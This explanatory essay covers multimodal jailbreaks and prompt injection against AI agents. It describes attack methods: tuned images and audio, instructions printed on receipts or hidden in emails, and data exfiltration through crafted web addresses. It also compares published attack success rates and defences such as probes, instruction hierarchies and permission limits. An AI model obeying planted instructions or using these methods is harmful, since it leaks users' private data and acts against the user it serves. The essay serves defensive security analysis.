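Two explanations could account for image and audio jailbreaks. The first is geometric. These inputs have so many finely adjustable values that an attacker can easily find a combination that causes harmful output, however thorough the safety training. The second is a gap in training. If safety training used mostly typed requests, the model may not refuse the same request in a picture or a recording. Better training data should fix the training gap but might do little about the geometric problem.

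Some of the strongest image attacks fit both explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a similar number of steps to jailbreak models whether or not the language model had safety training. Qi and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA based on Llama 2, which had much more safety training than Vicuna, the language model in MiniGPT-4. With an ordinary image, 9.2% of LLaVA's continuations of provocative text were toxic, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. A tuned image raised LLaVA's rate to 52.3%, so safety training had helped with ordinary inputs but not much with tuned images. This could reflect geometry, but it could also be because the language models had learned to refuse from text, before anyone connected them to an image encoder.

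Attacks that involve no tuning are better evidence of a training gap. Cui and colleagues tested FigStep, a hand-designed attack that moves a harmful request from the text into a picture. It raised the success rate on five of six open models, for example from 14% to 54% on Qwen2.5-VL, but lowered it on LLaVA. FigStep also rephrases the request, which may explain part of the increase. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, by contrast, pictures of words worked less well than typed text. The companies may have included pictures in their safety training, or the models may sometimes have misread the words.

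In a better experiment, researchers would train two copies of the same multimodal model, one to refuse harmful requests in text and the other to refuse the same requests in text, pictures and speech. They would then test each copy with plain pictures and recordings of harmful requests, and with ones tuned against that copy. If the broader training stopped both kinds of attack, the original problem was a training gap. If it stopped only the plain ones, geometry would be the likelier explanation for why the tuned ones still worked.

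Researchers could also keep the safety training fixed and reduce the attacker's freedom, for example by requiring every image vector to come from a short fixed list, much as token vectors do. If Fort's account is right, this would make the model considerably harder for an attacker to control. The two causes may not be completely separable, because the more freely an attacker can adjust an input, the easier it is to find vectors unlike anything in the training data.

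### Defending the image input

A robust encoder, which gives similar features for similar pictures, addresses the geometric problem. The certificates for encoder features described earlier are one example, but they hold only for changes up to a set size. A user who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can submit any picture, because it doesn't have to look ordinary to anyone else. Qi and colleagues point out that adversarial training and certification therefore offer little protection here, and in 2023 they also thought both required too much computation for models of this size. A robust encoder is more useful when an attacker has to hide the changes from someone else.

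Safety training with images and audio is meant to close the training gap. Testing the model with plain harmful requests can measure whether the gap has closed, but not how the model would respond to an image optimized to attack it. The safety training may also leave the model just as vulnerable to text jailbreaks, so total attack success rates could stay high even if images no longer add to them.

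Qi and colleagues tested another defence, which adds noise to each picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it. They measured how often MiniGPT-4 produced toxic continuations of provocative text. An adversarial image with no limit on its pixel changes raised this rate from 34.8% to 66.0%, and cleaning the image lowered it to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise. Cleaning worked less reliably on a fainter attack, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, where it lowered the rate from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%. They warn that an adaptive attack might do better against this defence.

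Sun and colleagues argue that restrictions on the whole system protect it better than defences inside the model. They borrow a formula from communications engineering,

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

and treat C as the information that gets through reliably, B as the range of permitted actions, and S/N as the ratio of useful signal to noise. Defences inside the model improve S/N, which has a smaller and smaller effect as it grows, while limits on the system change B directly. That contrast follows from their choice of formula, which is an analogy and not a measured law of language models. Their comparison of 15 defences also favoured limits on the system, though it used a scoring method they designed themselves.

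One such limit for a chatbot that only writes text is a separate filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the filter reads only the reply, it applies the same test whether the request arrived as text, an image or speech, and an attacker can't send it a tuned image directly. The attacker can still try to make the chatbot word a harmful reply so that the filter misses it.

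## How exposed are deployed multimodal assistants and agents?

In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that an assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The user is the victim, whereas in jailbreaking the user is usually the attacker. The danger is greatest with agents, which are assistants that can take actions such as sending messages, editing files or clicking buttons on a screen.

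### Planted instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand people.

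An attacker could also print the instruction on a receipt that somebody will photograph, put it in small type in a scanned contract, or speak it in a recording. None of these needs the finely tuned noise that made the classifier misread the panda picture. The model reads the words correctly, and its mistake is to obey them. The signs that misdirected drones and vehicles worked the same way. A more accurate image encoder doesn't prevent these attacks and could make them worse by reading smaller print. Certificates of robustness to small changes don't help either, since a printed sentence completely replaces the pixels it covers.

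Attackers can still hide an instruction from people by tuning an image or a recording. Kapoor and colleagues describe an attack in which Bagdasaryan and others hid adversarial content in an image or sound and added harmless typed text that prompted the model to act on it. Researchers have studied this kind of attack less than jailbreaks. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 14 are mainly about attempts to take control of a model's behaviour, compared with 21 about attacks on its safety training.

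Every input that can carry words gives outsiders another place to put instructions, but some inputs add much more exposure than others. A microphone adds little if it picks up only the user's voice, but more if it also picks up a video playing in the room, because the video's maker can then speak instructions to the assistant. Web browsing adds a great deal because, as Anthropic points out, every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could contain malicious instructions.

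The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. If an assistant only writes summaries, a planted instruction can produce a false summary, but if the same model has permission to send email, the instruction can make it leak the inbox. Manadhata and Wing's measure of attack surface reflects this difference, while an attack success rate counts both failures equally.

### Text tools compared with screens

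Developers mostly report attack success by surface (the kind of environment an agent works in) rather than by modality. The four surfaces Anthropic tests are coding, tool use (the agent calls other software), computer use (it operates a graphical interface) and web browsing, so voice is not covered.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, built a benchmark from 1,804 of the submitted attacks, choosing ones that worked on many models. It did so with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once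 in a given number of attempts on this benchmark.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Even a 0.1% success rate matters when attempts take little effort, since an attacker would hijack an average of one agent per thousand emails.

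For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. If those rates applied to a single agent, giving a screen to an agent that had worked only through tools would raise an attacker's chance of success from near zero to about 4%, because the attacker can choose where to plant the instruction.

An earlier model showed a much larger gap. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because 200 attempts at 17.8% each would almost certainly have broken all of them if they had been equally vulnerable.

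### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

Because a fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find successful injections. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios. In every test, Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario.

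The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with "probes", which flag anything in an agent's input that looks like a planted instruction. All the models could reason in writing before acting.

| Model | Coding, original attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% |
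| Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% |

Here Fable 5.1 was far easier to hijack in coding than in computer use, the opposite of the Gray Swan benchmark result. Much of this gap comes from a different safeguard, which has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier detects a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In computer use, only 10% of requests went to Opus 4.8.

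A safeguard against hackers seems to have made the coding agent easier to hijack. The 369 requests don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier determined which requests reached the model, and the most dangerous attacks may have gone to Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison, because none of its requests in the original coding test went to another model. Attacks on it succeeded more than seven times as often in computer use as in coding. But that ranking also reversed with the stronger coding attacker, which was trained longer on more varied attacks. A low success rate on one surface may mean only that nobody has tried hard enough to attack it yet.

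None of these tests isolates the effect of images. Computer use and coding differ in their tasks, available actions and attacks, as well as in how the agent receives information. A direct test would show the same agent the same planted sentence twice, once as page text and once in a screenshot, with the task and permissions unchanged.

### Attacks through a browser

Anthropic's browser test could come close to comparing attacks that an agent sees in screenshots with attacks that it reads in a page's text. Its 110 scenarios include both kinds, but the published results don't separate them. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario.

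Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt worked in 10 of the 110 scenarios. For Fable 5, the figures were 6.04% and 18 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block dangerous actions, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 and one succeeded against Fable 5.

If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Attempts in the same scenario probably aren't independent, and counting each scenario as one trial raises the limit to about 2.7% of scenarios. The attacks were also designed by testing them on an older model, Opus 4.7, so these results show that auto mode stops strong existing attacks, but they don't show how it would do against someone who could study it and adapt.

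### Figures from OpenAI and for Google's models

OpenAI separates direct injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material such as emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or the output of other software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded, about an eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

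We can't tell from these averages whether a photograph is riskier than an email, because they combine many routes into the model. OpenAI also tests Astra with images, but those tests measure whether it responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. A model could refuse every such request and still follow an instruction on a photographed receipt, because the instruction might ask for something normally acceptable, such as forwarding a message or changing an appointment.

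A model can resist harmful users and planted instructions to different degrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Yet in tests of malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents, it refused least often of the models compared.

In the Gray Swan benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate of any model not made by Anthropic, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards, and Qwen 3.8's results exclude the computer-use scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst.

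The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which is built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks against that model have succeeded. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures, but if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is another model that resists attacks on existing benchmarks and fails on a new one.

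Scores can also change when a benchmark adds new attacks. The Decoder reported that on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. After an update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The later tests also let older models answer some requests, though for Fable 5 those answers were no easier to hijack than its own.

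### Training models to ignore planted instructions

OpenAI credits much of its improvement to adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI then trains its assistants to resist this attacker's injections while still completing the user's task, because a model could otherwise avoid every injection by ignoring every document it is given.

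The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% comes from tests that also use GPT-Red. Astra may therefore be less resistant to attackers who work differently.

Training has to cover each new type of input in some way. A model that has learned to ignore commands in emails may also ignore them in photographs, since both contain words the user didn't write. Or it may have learned something narrower, such as distrusting text formatted as an email. Developers can test the same instruction as text, as a picture and as speech, then add training examples for any version the model still follows.

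### Filters for each kind of input

Input filters such as Anthropic's probes stop many attacks, but a persistent attacker can still get through. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. A filter is much more useful if the system also limits repeated attempts or alerts someone after the first few.

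The probes were less consistent in computer use. They prevented 70% to 85% of the original coding attacker's successes, but only 23% of successful computer-use attacks against Fable 5 and 35% against Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had too few successful attacks in computer use to compare usefully. Planted text may be harder to detect in a screenshot, but the format can't be the only factor, because the probes prevented 79% of Sonnet 5's computer-use failures when it ran without written reasoning.

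A system that adds speech needs a filter that works on speech. One option is to transcribe each recording and send the transcript through the existing text filter. This works well if the assistant receives only the transcript, because the filter and the assistant then receive the same text. If the assistant processes the sound directly, an attacker could tune a recording so that the assistant interprets it as a command while the transcription program produces a harmless transcript. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech showed that an attacker can have considerable control over a transcript.

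More inputs also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 such items per task will encounter at least one false alarm in about 39% of tasks. Making the filter less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

### Keeping the user's instructions separate

Another defense is to label each piece of text with its source and train the model to follow instructions only from the user and the developer. OpenAI calls this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy, and Astra scored 99.99% in tests of whether users could override higher-priority instructions. Labelling is fairly easy when an email program returns a message as a separate block of text, because the software can mark the whole block as written by an outsider.

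Screenshots are harder to label by source. One picture may contain the user's own notes, a website's buttons and a stranger's comment, and nothing in the pixels marks which is which. The agent also has to follow some on-screen instructions. If a page displays "enter your date of birth to continue", an agent that ignores it may be unable to finish the task.

A stricter design uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the invoice total, then add it to the spreadsheet". The second reads the invoice but can return only a number, which ordinary software puts in the spreadsheet. An instruction on the invoice can make the number wrong, but it can't add a step to the plan. This protection works whether the invoice is an email, a photograph or a voice message, as long as the second model's answer must fit a fixed format. The design suits predictable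 tasks much better than general computer use, where the next click usually depends on what just appeared on the screen.

A second view of the same material can sometimes expose an attack. White text on a white background is present in a web page's code but invisible in a screenshot, so a system that compared the two could flag words that users wouldn't see. This check would miss visible instructions, and it would raise false alarms because ordinary pages contain hidden menus and picture descriptions for blind readers.

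### Limits on what an agent can do

Adding an input modality doesn't weaken restrictions on an agent's actions, provided software outside the model enforces them. An agent without permission to send email can't forward an inbox, whether the command came in an attachment, a picture or a recording. Telling the model in its prompt not to send email gives much less protection, because an attack may make the model ignore that instruction.

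Anthropic notes that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and take action for the user. A designer can therefore reduce the danger by splitting those powers between agents. For example, one could read the web without access to private files, while another worked on the files without internet access. Removing the obvious ways to send data may not be enough, though. If an agent can open any web address, an attacker could tell it to open one that contains the stolen text, and the server at that address would record it.

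Many useful tasks need both powers, so systems also check individual actions. The second classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks potentially dangerous calls to other software. Since the probes check incoming material, an attack has to get past both the probes and this classifier. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get past both, but an attack that disguised its purpose well might evade both. The browser results don't show how much each layer contributed, because Anthropic turned the layers on at the same time.

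Systems can instead ask the user to approve an action. The request should come from software that displays the actual recipient, amount or file, because a hijacked model could misdescribe the action. But someone who has approved 40 harmless actions in a morning may not read the next request, so confirmation works best for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

None of these limits verifies that the information behind a permitted action is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the scanned invoice shows a false account number. The invoice contains no instruction for a filter to detect, the agent has permission to pay, and the user may approve the payment without knowing the correct number. The system could catch the fraud by comparing the invoice with an account number already on file, unless the attacker can alter that record too.
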